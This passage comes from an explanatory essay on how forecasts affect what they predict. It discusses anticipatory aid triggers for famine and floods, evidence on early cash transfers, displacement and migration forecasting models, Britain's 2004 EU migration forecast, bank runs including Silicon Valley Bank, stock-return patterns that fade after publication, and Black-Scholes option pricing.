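A larger payment could leave forecasters with no correct forecast to publish, as in the earlier example of donors who respond at a threshold. IPC analysts count planned aid that agencies will probably deliver, but an automatic payment arrives only if the analysts' projection is high enough. Suppose a district's food index will reach 0.8 without a payment and 0.6 with one. If the analysts count on the payment, they publish 0.6, the fund pays nothing and the index reaches 0.8. If they publish 0.8, the fund pays and the index reaches 0.6.

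The analysts can avoid this by forecasting what will happen without the payment. Once the aid is paid, a successful prevention looks the same as a false alarm, as with any warning that brings aid.

The rainfall condition helps partly, because aid money can't affect the rain. If the rains are good, the drought forecast was a false alarm. If they fail and hunger stays mild, it is still unclear whether the aid kept it mild or it would have been mild anyway.

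When a payment prevents a crisis, the records show what looks like a false alarm. This matters most when staff revise the thresholds. Suppose a trigger fires 20 times. Without payments there would have been 12 crises, and the payments prevent six of them. The records then show six crises and 14 apparent false alarms, although only eight were really false. If staff raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, they may cut off payments to the districts where payments were working. The original thresholds for Somalia avoid this problem because they are based on records from before the protocol existed, though ordinary relief had already affected those records.

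### Acting in vain

Aid workers call a payment for a crisis that never comes "acting in vain". It uses money and staff time that another district may have needed. Under the Somali protocol, it also uses up the district's one activation for the year, so a false alarm in January could leave the district without early help for a drought in September.

If aid is paid out and no drought follows, the loss is smaller than the sum paid, because poor households benefit from cash even in a good year. Suppose a payment of 100 dollars prevents losses of 250 dollars if drought comes. If the payment is worth nothing without a drought, paying makes sense when the chance of drought is above 40 per cent. If it is worth 60 dollars to the household without a drought, paying makes sense above about 21 per cent. A trigger for cash can therefore reasonably be set at a lower probability of drought than a trigger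 for aid such as trucked water, which villages may turn out not to need.

How often the money goes out also depends on whose forecast the trigger uses. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* reports that the January 2025 activation coincided with the freeze on US aid funding, which temporarily shut down FEWS NET. The protocol had relied on FEWS NET's projections, and HeiGIT switched to the IPC's in March.

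Seyffer and colleagues found that FEWS NET projected phase 4 or worse much more often than the IPC. In some central and southern districts of Somalia, FEWS NET projected it for 20 to 30 per cent of months and the IPC for 10 per cent at most. The weights in the food index magnify such differences. If 30 per cent of a district's people live in areas projected to be in phase 4 and the rest live in phase 2 areas, the index is 0.9 and the district qualifies. If the other organisation projects phase 3 for the same areas, the index is 0.3, which is too low for the district to qualify.

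Seyffer and colleagues conclude that a trigger using FEWS NET's data would have fired substantially more often between 2017 and 2025 than one using the IPC's. They base this on the number of severe projections, but the Red Cross protocol also has a rainfall condition that would have blocked some payments under either source, so the size of the difference for that protocol is uncertain. The IPC also publishes less often, about twice a year, which gives a district fewer chances to qualify. Anyone who switches from FEWS NET to the IPC and keeps the old threshold will probably release less money, even if conditions in the districts are the same. Seyffer and colleagues therefore recommend setting a new threshold for each source.

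### Does early cash change outcomes?

The most detailed evidence comes from Bangladesh, where the World Food Programme paid 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna River just before and during the floods of July 2020. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the payments. On 4 July, a forecast of high river flow started the preparations, and a second trigger on 11 July released the money. Each household got 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food. More than half received it on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the main gauging station. In the previous year's flood, similar aid arrived 100 days after the peak.

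A flood forecast is much easier to check than a hunger forecast when each triggers aid, because cash can reduce hunger but doesn't change the level of a river. The gauge showed that the flood forecast had been right, so the researchers only had to find out what effect the cash had.

The researchers could not randomise the payments in an emergency, so they compared households selected for payment with households left out for an administrative reason. The World Food Programme had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, so it left out households on the same lists whose bKash accounts were missing, blocked or inactive. Between 10 and 12 weeks after the transfers, the researchers telephoned 6,803 households selected for payment and 2,235 left out.

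| Outcome | Households left out | Difference for households selected |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.03 | +0.38 |
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | +6 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 points |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | −3 points |
| Food consumption score, from 0 to 112 | 39.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |
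| Amount borrowed by those who borrowed | 8,596 taka | −286 taka (not significant) |
| Paid hours per adult in the past week | 9.25 | +0.03 (not significant) |

These effects are modest, but the benefit during the flood itself may have been larger. In a smaller survey five months later, 29 per cent of the households left out recalled an adult going a whole day without eating, and households selected for payment were 62 per cent less likely to report this. People may have misremembered after five months, and those who got the money may have felt they ought to report a benefit.

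The comparison group is good but not perfect, because households with working bKash accounts were slightly better educated and the researchers had no data on either group's income before the flood. Among respondents with no schooling, the gains in children's meals and life satisfaction remained, but the effects on preparation and asset losses were no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was half the size. The gain in life satisfaction may also partly reflect disappointment among people who saw their neighbours get money. An earlier version by Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) also reported better adult diets and cheaper borrowing, but neither effect is significant in the published results.

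The payments may have helped partly by warning households of the flood. Only 60 per cent of the households not selected for payment said they had received an early warning, and those selected were slightly more likely to say so. The World Food Programme had not told the selected households that a flood was coming, but they may have inferred it from an unexpected payment in the flood season. Pople and colleagues could not separate this effect from the effect of having money to spend.

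The study compares cash with no cash, so it provides less evidence about timing than its title suggests. Some households received their money on 30 July, about a week after the most common date of the local flood peak. Three months after the flood, they were doing about as well on most measures as households paid on 14 July. Households were not randomly assigned to payment dates and the later group was smaller, but the result is a reason to doubt that a few days made much difference in the long run.

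Giving everyone the same cash and randomising when it arrives isolates the effect of timing. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) did this in Bangladesh and Nepal, comparing payments within days of a flood with the same payments months later. It tested whether fast payment increased the total benefit or only moved it forward in time, and found overall gains in food security and psychological well-being. The World Food Programme's summary, *Impact evaluation of Anticipatory Action in Nepal* (2025), reports similar gains and less use of harmful ways of coping, but it probably concerns the same Nepalese trial and so should not count as separate confirmation.

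A randomised trial in flood-prone, conflict-affected north-east Nigeria found a narrower advantage for early payment. According to the International Rescue Committee, households that got cash before the flood prepared more, invested more in productive assets and relied less on harmful ways of coping than those paid after the flood peaked. But its report *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* found that food security improved greatly in both groups. Early payment seems to have changed what people did with the money more clearly than how well they ate.

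Drought is a harder case because it develops over months and has no obvious peak. In *The Earlier the Better?*, Pople, Premand and colleagues (2025) explain that paying before the lean season is not necessarily better than paying during it, because rural families in Niger may sensibly eat more in the seasons when they work hardest or when food is cheap. Their randomised trial in Niger compares large early payments, triggered by satellite data, with payments at the traditional time.

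*Does Anticipatory Cash Transfers Help?*, by Niazi, Poudel and colleagues, followed 1,635 households in Baidoa, southern Somalia, through three surveys in 2024 and 2025. Households that received early cash increased their savings and crop reserves more than a comparison group did. The payments were not randomly assigned, so this result depends on the two groups having had similar trends beforehand. The form of payment may matter too. The Anticipation Hub reports research in Somalia in which lump sums paid before a drought reduced livestock losses but instalments did not, perhaps because a family can't buy a season's fodder with a small instalment.

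*Cash, Crops and Climate*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a randomised trial that began after drought triggers fired in Chad in April and May 2026. The trial tests early lump sums and the value of adding seeds to cash, and should provide better evidence on drought. For now, the case for paying early is stronger for floods than for drought, although the Somali protocol and most famine warnings deal with drought.

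### What a threshold does to the people who classify hunger

If a rating can release money, the people who decide it have a reason to exaggerate, and many donors suspect that they do. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, the 2025 study in *Nature Food* mentioned earlier, found that assessments of current conditions underestimate hunger. It did not cover projections. The IPC had asked for an evaluation in 2021, according to UC Santa Barbara.

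The researchers checked whether unusually many areas fell just below the 20 per cent line for phase 3, using 9,394 assessments made between 2017 and 2023. Committees usually round to the nearest 5 per cent, so "just below" means 15 per cent. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many areas would have had each percentage if the line did not exist. They found 46 per cent more areas at 15 per cent than the curve implied, 15 per cent fewer at 25 and 19 per cent fewer at 30. The shortfall at 20 per cent was small and not statistically significant. Committees trying to attract money would have produced an excess at or above the line.

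The manuscript overstates this result when it concludes that 46 per cent of areas in phase 2 should probably be in phase 3. If there are 46 extra areas for every 100 expected, about a third of the areas at 15 per cent are surplus (46 out of 146). Phase 2 also includes areas with lower percentages.

The better-known estimate averages the hunger indicators and puts 293 million people in crisis, against the official 227 million. It comes from a smaller set of 1,849 assessments in 15 countries for which the researchers had the survey data. Both totals count people again each time a committee reassessed their area, so they don't show how many people were hungry at any one time. The ratio between them is more informative, and it implies that the committees missed more than one in five people in crisis. Using the indicator that shows the most hunger in each area, instead of the average, gives 488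 million, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

The researchers estimate that bunching near the 20 per cent line accounts for about 4.3 million of the 66 million people missing from the count, or 6.5 per cent. Even if the line makes committees cautious, something else must explain most of the undercount.

The average of the indicators may be too high. Nobody can observe the true number of hungry people, and the IPC trains its committees to interpret the indicators rather than simply average them. Eating wild plants, for example, is a sign of desperation in some places and ordinary in others. The researchers recalculated the average without each indicator in turn and still found an undercount, so no single bad indicator explains it. But committees might be right to discount different indicators in different places, which this test would not detect.

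Committees may also lower their figures because they expect food aid to arrive. The researchers could check this only in Afghanistan, where they found a weak association that neither confirms nor rules out this explanation. Rounding is a less likely cause, because the bunching also appears in unrounded figures.

The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more. This fits the researchers' suggestion that committees fear being accused of raising false alarms, but committees may also honestly judge an alarming indicator unreliable when the others contradict it. They meet in private, so the data can't show which motive they had. The researchers found no undercount of people in phase 4 or worse, for whom the guidance is clearer, which suggests that ambiguity explains much of the undercount.

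If committees make the same cautious choices in their projections, a single step of rounding could decide whether a dry district gets an automatic payment. Under the Somali protocol, a district projected to have 15 per cent of its people in crisis throughout is in phase 2 at most and scores 0 on the food index. At 20 per cent it is in phase 3 and scores 1, well above the 0.7 it needs. Researchers could test whether the money itself changes the ratings by comparing the bunching in a country before and after an agency ties a payment to the 20 per cent line.

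## What do forecasts of displacement and migration set off?

A forecast that 100,000 refugees are on their way can prompt people to do opposite things, whereas nearly everyone who acts on a hunger forecast wants less hunger. An aid agency may stock up on tents and a mayor may look for school places, while a diplomat may try to stop the fighting and an interior minister may close the border. How these responses affect the forecast's accuracy depends on whether it counts people who leave home or people who arrive somewhere else.

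### Two forecasting models

Foresight is a machine-learning model that the Danish Refugee Council, an aid organisation, developed with IBM and has used since 2020. It forecasts the total number of people displaced within and from a country one to three years ahead. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *DRC Foresight Model* (2020), the model uses 148 indicators from 18 sources, on subjects such as conflict, the economy and governance. It uses data going back to 1995 to learn how these indicators relate to displacement.

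Analysts can also use the system described in *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment* (Nair, Madsen and Kjærum, 2023) to explore what would happen if, say, conflict increased by 5 per cent. The system adjusts its forecast using an estimate of how displacement has varied with conflict in that country. Where there is too little data, as in Myanmar, it uses an estimate based on 25 countries. Analysts can vary the economy, conflict, the natural environment, governance and population, but not border policy, which the model doesn't directly take into account.

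*An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025) describes a UNHCR model that estimates probabilities rather than exact numbers. Each month, it estimates how likely it is that a large number of refugees and asylum seekers will leave a country, and that the number will suddenly jump, one, three and six months ahead. "Large" can mean a rate of 2,000 to 25,000 people a year, depending on how big a response the agency is planning. The model combines 95 variables, including another team's conflict forecasts. Unlike Foresight, it counts only people who cross a border.

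### How accurate the models are

Kjærum and Madsen (2025), in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, assess 214 Foresight displacement forecasts for 26 countries. The average error was 19 per cent and the median 11 per cent, and 60 per cent of the forecasts were too low. They also looked at 123 of the response plans that aid agencies write together each year. The plans' displacement figures were wrong by 23 per cent on average, compared with 19 per cent for Foresight.

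Displacement often changes slowly, so repeating last year's figure works well in some countries. In tests on Afghanistan for 2010 to 2015, Foresight's error one year ahead was 6.9 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent from assuming no change. Foresight did much better in Myanmar, with an error of 8.1 per cent against 15.1. But Nair and colleagues acknowledge that Foresight would have missed the flight of close to a million Rohingya from Myanmar in 2017, the kind of event agencies most need to know about in advance.

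Henningsen tested UNHCR's model on March to June 2024. Sudden increases make up only about 3 per cent of cases. Given two cases of different kinds, the model ranked them correctly at least 79 per cent of the time. It was more reliable for larger movements, but its higher probabilities for sudden increases were too high. Henningsen therefore advises against using it to trigger aid automatically.

In March 2025, the Danish Refugee Council forecast that displacement would rise by 4.2 million people in 2025 and another 2.5 million in 2026. These figures should be read as net changes, because the council's Foresight model predicts totals. If five million people flee and three million return home, the total rises by two million. Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* (2025) instead describes the figures as additional people forced from their homes.

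Any comparison of these forecasts with what happened must also allow for the model's usual error. The Council expected Sudan to account for 2.1 million of the two-year increase, on top of 12.6 million people already displaced since April 2023. An error of 11 per cent on 12.6 million would be about 1.4 million people, and an error of 19 per cent would be 2.4 million, so the usual error is about as large as the predicted increase. A 2025 total well below the forecast would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had prevented displacement. The forecast also came at a bad time for raising money, because the United States had just cancelled 83 per cent of its aid agency's contracts.

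### One forecast, several responses

Suppose an agency forecasts that fighting will drive 100,000 people from their homes, and that 60,000 of them will cross into a neighbouring country. The table shows how different responses might change those numbers. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Response | People who leave home | People who arrive next door |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 100,000 | 60,000 |
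| Mediators stop half the fighting | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Early food aid lets some families stay | 90,000 | 54,000 |
| The neighbour prepares shelter and schools | 100,000 | 60,000, or slightly more |
| The neighbour closes its border | 100,000 | 10,000 |

If the border closes, 50,000 fewer people arrive than forecast, but the number who flee their homes is exactly as forecast. The 50,000 who would have crossed are still displaced, now trapped in a country at war. Judged only by arrivals, closing the border looks better than stopping half the fighting. Some people might also stay at home because they have nowhere to go, which would reduce the number displaced without making anyone safer.

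A closed border would affect the two models differently. Foresight's total would stay about the same, since it includes people displaced within their own country. UNHCR's model could appear to have raised a false alarm, because it counts only people who leave the country. Separate forecasts for an open and a closed border would avoid this confusion.

A forecast could also affect the people it is about. Nair and colleagues note that displaced people often say they left because others were leaving. They are trackers, like depositors in a bank run, so a forecast that most of their town would flee might persuade them to go. Foresight seems unlikely to have this effect because it gives planners national totals and does not predict which towns will empty.

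None of the studies described here measures how a forecast changed the number of people who moved, but the response plans provide some indirect evidence. Kjærum and Madsen found that about 70 per cent of 140 plans underestimated displacement. If agencies regularly prevented the displacement they planned for, we would expect more plans to overestimate it than underestimate it. Aid may still have kept some people at home, since the underestimates might have been even larger without it, but there is no sign that these forecasts are usually self-defeating. That makes sense, because agencies mostly plan help for people who have already fled.

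Researchers could use Foresight's test results as a baseline for a better study. Most of the 214 forecasts must be reconstructions of what the model would have predicted in earlier years, because there are about eight per country and the system has been running only since 2020. Nobody could have reacted to a reconstruction, just as nobody can react to a sealed forecast. If the forecasts published since 2020 were too high much more often than the reconstructions, researchers would have a reason to check whether responses to the published forecasts had reduced displacement.

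The Council's newer model, AHEAD, could allow another test. It predicts displacement three to four months ahead in small areas of the Sahel, and the Council is using such forecasts for anticipatory action. Kjærum and Madsen consider a rule that agencies would act when the model predicted at least 1,200 more displaced people. Researchers could then compare areas where the prediction was just above that figure with areas where it was just below. In tests on past data, the rule would have led to the right decision 69 per cent of the time, with 14 per cent false alarms and 17 per cent misses.

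### Britain's forecast of 2003

In May 2004, eight eastern European countries joined the European Union. Existing members could restrict workers from those countries for up to seven years. The British government let them work immediately, and a forecast it had commissioned became notorious for predicting that few would come.

The forecast, by Christian Dustmann and colleagues, was for net immigration of 5,000 to 13,000 people a year, averaged over ten years. Dustmann and Preston (2014), in *How Early Estimates for Migration Flows after EU Enlargement in 2004*, put the actual figure at 423,000 over nine years, or about 47,000 a year. The true number was probably higher, since the 2011 census found more people than the migration statistics implied. Politicians made the error look larger by comparing the annual forecast with totals for several years, or with everyone who had arrived, including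 those who later left. For example, the Select Committee on Economic Affairs' *Measuring and Predicting Immigration from Eastern Europe* reports that more than 765,000 workers had registered by the end of 2007, but that figure is cumulative and includes workers who had since left.

The forecast assumed that other large EU countries, particularly Germany, would open their labour markets too, but only Ireland and Sweden joined Britain in doing so. Dustmann overstated when he told the BBC, in *Prof says his '13,000 EU migrants' report 'misinterpreted'*, that "everybody expected" the others to open. When Britain announced its decision in December 2002, the campaign group Migration Watch UK was already warning, in *Free movement of East European labour has 'potentially massive consequences'* (2002), that other major economies were delaying.

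#### Did the forecast lead Britain to open its labour market?

The forecast can't have caused the original decision, because it came later. The foreign secretary announced the policy on 10 December 2002, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament, and the Home Office published the forecast the following June. Portes (2025), in *From EU expansion to Brexit*, also concludes that the forecast was not a major factor, and gives more weight to Britain's wish for allies among the new members and its demand for workers. The government also could not require visas from the new EU citizens, so it expected that restricting their right to work would lead to a lot of illegal working.

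The forecast may still have helped keep the policy in place. In November 2003, a Home Office minister cited it when telling Parliament that the numbers "will not be significant", while noting that Britain could reintroduce restrictions if necessary (Hansard, 2003). The home secretary confirmed the policy in February 2004. A much higher forecast might have made the policy politically harder to keep, but there is no direct evidence that ministers would have changed their minds.

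#### How much of the error came from the response?

The forecast probably caused none of its own error. It was conditional on Britain opening its labour market, so even if it had persuaded ministers to do so, that would only have met the condition. If it prevented a change of policy, it increased immigration, but that did not make the forecast wrong.

Part of the error came from the other countries' restrictions, and there is no sign that Germany chose its restrictions because of a British report. Dustmann and colleagues had warned in 2003 that if Germany stayed closed, up to a third of the people expected there might go to Britain instead. They had forecast net immigration to Germany of 20,000 to 210,000 a year, so Britain would have received roughly 7,000 to 70,000 extra people a year. Adding these numbers to the main forecast gives a range of 12,000 to 83,000 a year. Dustmann and Preston,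 who both worked on the original forecast, point out that the actual figure is within this range, but the range is too wide for that to count as much of a success.

In *Labour mobility within the EU*, Fic, Holland and colleagues (2011) also found clear evidence that the restrictions diverted workers from Germany to Britain and Ireland. But they warned against overemphasising this effect, because economic conditions and demographics also influenced where people went, and often mattered more. The forecasting model was also weak. There had been little migration from the new member states, so Dustmann and colleagues had to base their estimates on migration from other countries, and they urged readers to treat the results with great caution. In July 2003, Migration Watch UK (2003) suggested a more plausible figure of 40,000 a year, which proved much closer than the official forecast, though it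 admitted that all such estimates were guesswork.

### How governments use migration forecasts

The British ministers used a forecast to defend a decision they had already made. *Predicting Irregular Migration* (Angenendt, Koch and Tjaden, 2023), a study for the German research institute SWP, found this to be a common use of migration figures. The researchers spoke to 26 people from German ministries, European institutions, research projects and charities who planned, produced or used such forecasts.

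Angenendt and colleagues found that forecasts often had little influence on decisions. Ministries lacked the staff and time to study them, and had no regular procedure for using them. The EU's asylum agency had built a model to predict asylum applications over four-week periods, but considered the forecasts too unreliable to share with member states. Europe was unprepared for the large numbers of refugees who arrived in 2015, but a lack of forecasts was not the main problem. There had been plenty of signs that more people would come, and politicians had paid too little attention to them.

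Governments kept investing in forecasts partly because they were politically useful. Forecasts could make a government look in control, give one ministry an advantage over another, or help an agency raise money. Charities had a similar motive, and both the Danish Refugee Council and Save the Children named fundraising as one reason for building their models. Foresight, the Council's model, tends to underestimate displacement, which suggests that the Council has not tuned it to produce alarming numbers despite this motive.

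Forecasts can also lead to tighter borders. Frontex, the EU's border agency, rates sections of the external border by risk and shares its warnings so that governments can respond, for example by sending more guards. More guards could help with rescues and asylum claims, but Angenendt and colleagues observe that the usual aim in Europe is to deter people from coming. In a later article, *Migration forecasting*, Angenendt and Koch (2024) warn that forecasts used to stoke fear may lead governments to close crossings to asylum seekers, though they don't give an example of a forecast that caused a closure.

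Some forecasters have limited what they publish because of this risk. The Danish Refugee Council had planned to predict where displaced people would go, but restricted Foresight to predicting how many would leave home. Angenendt and colleagues attribute this to fear of political misuse. The Centre for Humanitarian Data also mentions problems with accuracy and access to data, so that fear may not have been the only reason.

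ITFlows, an EU-funded research project, built a tool to predict how many asylum seekers would arrive in Europe. The researchers meant it to help charities and local authorities prepare for the arrivals, but Frontex and the European Commission were interested in using it more widely. In 2022, a group of individuals and civil society organisations called for the tool to be withdrawn, arguing that it could help border forces turn people back illegally. The researchers replied that it had a clearly defined humanitarian purpose, and they rejected the wider use. Their reply answers criticism of their intentions, but a forecast of arrivals is equally useful to someone who wants to stop them, and the project still needed more funding.

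### Climate migration and border enforcement

In *Estimating the Future of Migration*, Abbey argues that the United States and the European Union use forecasts of climate displacement to justify militarising their borders, and that the apparent objectivity of the numbers hides the role of race in deciding who counts as a threat. On this view, a large forecast can help to prevent the arrivals it predicts, without reducing the droughts and floods that displace people.

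Politicians may plausibly use large numbers in this way, but it is harder to show that the numbers caused the enforcement. Abbey dates the militarisation of these borders to the early 2000s and describes it as a response to several perceived security threats, so governments might have spent about as much without any climate estimates. To show that the estimates had an effect, researchers would need to find changes in spending or policy that followed prominent estimates and that other events could not explain.

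Some of the best-known forecasts also give little support to the idea that climate change will send huge numbers of people to Europe. The World Bank's Groundswell reports, as Angenendt and colleagues describe them, model movement within countries and emphasise development that would help people stay where they are. The Africa Climate Mobility Initiative also models movement across borders, but projects that most people will remain in their own countries. Its lower-emissions scenarios show more movement than its higher-emissions ones, perhaps because severe climate damage prevents some people from leaving. These findings are a good reply to anyone who cites climate forecasts as proof of a coming invasion, but a politician can still quote the total and leave out where people are expected to go.

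## Do financial and economic forecasts bring about or undo what they predict?

People who believe a financial forecast can act on it within minutes, and their reactions show up in market prices. Researchers therefore have much more data on financial forecasts than on famine warnings or migration forecasts. A prediction that a bank will fail tends to fulfil itself, but a published tip that certain shares are cheap tends to lose its value as more people follow it.

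### A bank with two correct forecasts

Economists usually explain bank runs with a model that Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates it with a bank where 100 people each deposit one dollar. The bank invests the money in projects that double in value over two periods but return only the original sum if the bank ends them after one. After the first period, 25 depositors will need their money, though nobody knows in advance which 25. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits.

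If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank pays them $32 and keeps $68 invested. This grows to $136, enough to pay $1.81 to each of the other 75. But each extra withdrawal leaves less for those who wait.

| Early withdrawals | Still invested | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $68.00 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $36.00 | $1.44 |
| 57 | $27.04 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $10.40 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing | nothing |

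A depositor who doesn't need the money yet has to guess how many others will withdraw. Waiting pays more than the $1.28 from withdrawing now if 56 or fewer withdraw, and less if 57 or more do. Forecasts of 25 and 100 withdrawals are both self-consistent, meaning that each comes true if everyone believes it. A forecast of 60 is not self-consistent, because everyone who believed it would withdraw.

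The bank's investments are equally good in both cases. Diamond points out that a newspaper story could start a run even if many depositors knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect others to act on it.

Small doubts don't start a run in this model. Depositors panic only if they expect more than 56 withdrawals, so a forecast of 30 would leave them calm. Diamond infers that a run needs a signal that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A queue stretching into the street is such a signal, so it made sense for banks to build lobbies large enough to keep queues inside.

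The bank could prevent a run by announcing that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. Those who wait would then be sure of their $1.81 and have no reason to panic. However, this works well only if the bank knows how many people will really need cash. If 35 do, ten of them go without.

Deposit insurance avoids this problem. The government promises to pay depositors in full, out of taxes if necessary, so a depositor who can wait will get $1.81 however many others withdraw. Only 25 depositors then withdraw early, whatever anyone predicts, and a forecast of 100 is wrong. In the model, the government never has to pay anything, because the promise prevents the run. In practice, insurance can encourage banks to take more risks, and Diamond accepts that this may happen if regulation is poor.

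### Silicon Valley Bank

American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit, because many of its customers were technology start-ups with large balances. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

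Many customers had been discussing the bank on Twitter. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, tested whether such discussion made the crisis worse for American banks generally. Tweets posted during a run may result from a bank's troubles as well as cause them, so the researchers measured how much people had tweeted about each bank beforehand. According to their 2025 revision, banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run. Among banks that were already vulnerable, those with more Twitter exposure also tended to lose more deposits that quarter.

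In a June 2023 draft, Cookson and colleagues estimated that stock-market losses were 6.6 points larger for the most exposed third of banks than for the rest. They also linked negative tweets to immediate losses. In the revision, they found that the amount of attention amplified the risk of a run, especially when many people retweeted the messages, but negative sentiment did not. This fits Diamond's account, since depositors can tell from a widely shared tweet, whatever its tone, that other depositors have seen it.

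The study is less conclusive about withdrawals. Hourly deposit figures were not readily available, so Cookson and colleagues used share prices to judge the run's severity. Banks with high Twitter exposure may also have customers who know each other well and would have spread the alarm by telephone anyway. The researchers found no other characteristic of the banks that explained the result, but they could not observe private conversations. Silicon Valley Bank had also made real losses, so people had grounds for predicting trouble. Public discussion probably made a real weakness more dangerous, but nobody has measured by how much for that bank.

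### Stock-market patterns that fade after publication

Suppose a published study reports that shares of a certain kind earn 10 per cent a year while comparable shares earn 5 per cent. A share of the first kind costs $100 and will be worth $110 in a year. Readers who believe the study will buy the share until its price reaches about $104.76, at which point it too will earn 5 per cent. By raising the price, publication removes the high return that the study predicted.

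This happens only if the shares were too cheap. If they earned more because they were riskier, readers would have no reason to rush to buy them, and the pattern would survive publication. The pattern could also be a fluke that the researcher found by testing many variables. It would then disappear once the original data ended, whether or not anybody published it.

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) is the best-known attempt to separate these explanations. McLean and Pontiff collected 97 predictors from 80 published studies. For most of them, they calculated the returns from buying the fifth of shares that the predictor ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest. They compared these returns across three periods: the years the original study covered, the gap between the end of its data and its publication, which averaged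 56 months, and the years after publication.

McLean and Pontiff found that the average strategy earned 0.58 per cent a month in the original data. Its return was 26 per cent lower than that between the end of the data and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. Luck could explain the first fall, because the study was not yet in print. But some traders had probably read early drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26 per cent as the most that luck could explain. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to publication. Those 32 points are about 43 per cent of the return that was left before publication.

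Other changes suggest that traders were responding to the studies and that the original patterns were not all flukes. After publication, investors traded the shares in a study more and bet more heavily against those it had ranked lowest. Returns fell most for strategies whose shares were cheap and easy to trade. The strategies' returns also began to rise and fall with those of previously published strategies, as they would if the same funds were using all of them.

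The division between luck and publication is less secure. In a 2013 draft, McLean and Pontiff studied 82 predictors and estimated a fall of about 10 per cent from luck and 35 per cent in total, which would leave 25 points for publication. Later researchers have raised further doubts:

- Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts, in *The History of the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2018), tested predictors based on company accounts in the decades before the original samples. Most did much worse there too. Publication can't have affected earlier decades, so many of the original results probably owed a good deal to luck.
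- Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann, in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had a computer search about 29,000 accounting ratios for any that would have predicted returns. Roughly half of the predictability survived after the sample ended, much as it did for predictors from academic journals.
- Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller, in *Anomalies across the Globe* (2020), studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets. Only the United States had a reliable fall in returns after publication.

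The computer search is the most serious challenge, because it suggests that returns might have fallen about as much if nobody had published the studies. However, traders may have found the unpublished ratios through computer searches of their own. In that case traders would still have caused the decline, but not because of publication.

The international result is harder to interpret. Investors anywhere can read an American journal, so if publication has little effect abroad, it may be because trading on the results costs more there. American returns may also have fallen for other reasons, such as the spread of cheap computerised trading. McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general trend over time and still found that publication had an effect. Publication probably reduces these returns, but the 32-point estimate depends on how well the gap measures luck.

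Even on McLean and Pontiff's figures, about 42 per cent of the average return remained after publication. Morgenstern's claim that a widely accepted forecast must fail is therefore too strong even in financial markets, where people profit directly from trading on a forecast until it stops working.

### A formula that option prices approached and then left

A call option is the right to buy a share at an agreed price on a later date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost:

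C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

- C is the price of the option and S is the current price of the share.
- K is the agreed price, T is the time left in years, and r is the interest rate.
- N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. Here d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.
- σ is volatility, a measure of how much the share's price will vary.

Traders can look up every input except σ, the share's volatility, so the price they calculate depends on a forecast of how much the share will move. Ignoring interest, a three-month option to buy a $100 share at $100 is worth $3.99 if volatility is 20 per cent and $5.98 if it is 30 per cent.

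The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo interviewed its traders and regulators for *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003). They found that prices at first differed considerably from those the formula gave. Black then began selling sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried around the exchange floor. They sold options that cost more than the sheet indicated and bought those that cost less. These trades pushed prices towards the formula's, and by the late 1970s the typical difference was about 2 per cent.

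MacKenzie and Millo conclude that the formula helped to create the prices it described. The order of events supports them, but trading also became cheaper in those years, and borrowing to trade became easier. The formula assumes that both cost nothing, so prices might have moved closer to it even if few traders had used the sheets. There is also evidence that investors priced options sensibly long before 1973. Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh, in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes* (2006), studied the Johannesburg market of the early twentieth century and concluded that its investors understood intuitively what made an option valuable. The sheets probably made Chicago's prices converge faster and more closely, but traders did not need the formula to price options roughly correctly.

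On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent in a day. Under the assumptions of the Black-Scholes formula, a fall of that size is practically impossible. After the crash, traders began to charge much more for options that pay out when the market collapses. With the share at $100 and volatility at 20 per cent, the formula gives a price of about 4 cents for a three-month right to sell at $80. A seller who fears a crash might demand 40 cents, which is the formula's price at 30 per cent volatility. If the formula were right, every option on a share would imply the same volatility, because a share can have only one volatility at a time, but since 1987 options on the same share have generally implied different ones.

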